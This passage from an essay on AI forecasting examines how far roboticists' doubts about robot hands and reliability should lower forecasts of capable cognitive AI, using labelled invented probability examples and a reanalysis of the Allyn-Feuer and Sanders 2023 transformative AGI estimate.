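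He now urges himself to predict only in fields where he knows something, which is a sensible rule. At the end of 2017, with Bitcoin at around $14,000, he almost predicted when it would fall to $200, but he left the prediction out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency prices. He has not applied the rule very strictly, since his lists include spaceflight and quantum computers. Still, by that rule, his view of robot hands should count for much more than his view of whether AI will replace office workers.

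### Roboticists who disagree

Some roboticists are more optimistic than Brooks. Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that his median date for robots able to run a household by themselves was about 2030. Brooks doubts that an affordable robot will even be able to find its way around almost any home before 2035. Some other roboticists think the hardware is ready, researchers have already published most of the necessary ideas, and general-purpose robots could arrive as suddenly as ChatGPT did.

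Both men have a commercial interest in being right, Levine through Physical Intelligence and Brooks through his current company, Robust.AI. The company sells wheeled robots for warehouses and factories that don't need human-like hands or, as Brooks points out, remote operators.

Levine and Brooks also have different experience. Levine researches how robots learn, so he finds out quickly whether a new model can do a new chore. Brooks has spent decades learning what happens to robots after customers buy them. A reader could reasonably trust Levine more on how soon a robot will do the laundry in a test home, and Brooks more on how long it will take to turn that robot into a reliable product. Neither has had much practice at predicting the effect of AI that can do robotics research itself.

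Because roboticists disagree with each other, it is misleading to cite them as a single authority for late dates. Someone who hears only from Brooks, or only from the founders of robot companies, will underestimate how uncertain the field is.

### An invented example

The effect of a roboticist's testimony depends on how often the outcome needs robots. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of capable cognitive AI by some date is 0.5, and the chance of good robots by then, *given* such AI, is 0.6. A roboticist then persuades the forecaster to lower the 0.6 to 0.2. If *a* is the chance of capable AI, *r* the chance of good robots given that AI, and *n* the share of cases in which the outcome needs robots, then:

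chance of the outcome = *a* × (1 − *n* + *n* × *r*)

For simplicity, the formula assumes that capable AI always produces the outcome once any robots it needs are available. The last column of the table shows the results if the forecaster also lowers the chance of capable AI from 0.5 to 0.4.

| How often the outcome needs robots | Before the testimony | Lower chance of good robots | Lower chance of capable AI as well |
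| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| In half of cases | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| In a tenth of cases | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Never | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The roboticist's view of robots cuts the chance of an outcome that always needs them, such as machines doing nearly all human labour, by two thirds. It lowers the chance of an outcome that needs robots in a tenth of cases by only two percentage points. Also lowering the chance of capable AI takes another nine points off that second outcome. So forecasts about research or desk work depend mostly on whether doubts about robots should extend to AI.

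The words "given such AI" are easy to overlook. If a roboticist says there is a 20% chance of good robots by a certain date, that figure normally includes the possibility that AI will disappoint. Suppose good robots will come only if AI is capable, and the chance of capable AI is 50%. The chance of good robots *given* capable AI is then 40%, and an outcome that always needs robots has a probability of 20%. Multiplying the roboticist's 20% by the 50% chance of capable AI would wrongly give 10%, because it counts the doubt about AI twice.

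### When doubts about robots are evidence about AI

Poor robots are evidence against capable cognitive AI only if they are more likely in a world where such AI is far away. Suppose robot hands would be as bad as they are today in 90% of the worlds where capable AI is far away, but in only 60% of those where it is close. Starting from even odds, seeing bad hands lowers the chance that capable AI is close to 0.4:

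(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

If bad robot hands are equally likely in both kinds of world, the chance stays at 0.5. They should be about equally likely if Moravec was right that reasoning is easier to automate than handling objects.

Whether robots' failures are good evidence about cognitive AI therefore depends on why robots struggle. If they lack touch sensors and durable motors, as Brooks and Lee argue, their failures are very weak evidence about AI's ability to do science or law. These hardware limits are Brooks's strongest argument that capable robots will arrive late, but they give little reason to expect cognitive AI to arrive late. If existing robot bodies are good enough and the software controlling them is at fault, as Cotra suspects, the failures are better evidence that AI still lacks something, perhaps the ability to learn from a few attempts or to cope with surprises.

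Roboticists' doubts about reliability carry over more easily to purely cognitive AI. An AI agent that deals with customers and live websites faces some of the same difficulties as a robot. It cannot predict with certainty what it will observe next, it may not detect when a situation is beyond its abilities, and it cannot always test a risky action safely beforehand. Roboticists' experience of how slowly reliability improves would therefore justify lowering the 0.5 if "capable AI" means AI that companies can run unsupervised for months. It would justify a much smaller reduction for mathematics, where a computer can check the results and discard the failures.

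Even then, direct evidence should usually come first. Ballantyne imagines a mechanic with two reliable tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and another that takes hours. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can skip the slow one. The quickest way to find out whether AI can do research or desk work is to test it on that work. Once forecasters know how it performs on software tasks that take a person a day, a robot's trouble with a dishwasher should change their estimate only slightly.

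### A published forecast that includes robots

In a 2023 essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, in a forecast that includes a separate step for robots. They estimated the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. The table combines their last five steps, which concern regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression. The final column shows what the overall chance would be if the step in that row were certain.

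| Step | Their estimate | Overall chance without this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 0.7% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 1.0% |
| Computing for a human-equivalent AI at under $25 an hour | 16% | 2.5% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 0.7% |
| Much greater production of chips and power | 46% | 0.9% |
| No derailment by any of the five events | 38% | 1.1% |

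Removing the robot step raises the forecast from 0.40% to 0.67%, still below 1%. A much more pessimistic roboticist who gave that step a 20% chance would lower the forecast to 0.13%. Across this range, the estimate for the robot step changes the forecast fivefold, but by only about half a percentage point.

Removing the robot step does not quite turn this into a forecast of purely cognitive AI, because other steps also involve the physical world, including the one for chips and power. The authors doubted that AI would learn faster than people partly because many skills, such as driving, need practice in real situations. If the steps for learning, robots, and chips and power were all certain, the forecast would rise to 3.6%. That is still low, even though the calculation is generous to cognitive AI, which would need some chips and some way to learn.

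One critic argued that if physical tasks were so hard, the most likely route to transformation would avoid them. People can learn to do research in about 20 years, so an AI that learned no more efficiently but ran ten times as fast could learn in two, and could then help to automate physical work. Another warned that people struggle to imagine a world where all the earlier steps have succeeded. They keep picturing today's robots and factories, so their estimates for the later steps are too low. The authors replied that they had allowed for AI speeding up the later steps. Their 60% for robots suggests that they expected capable AI to help, since it is three times the invented roboticist's 20%.
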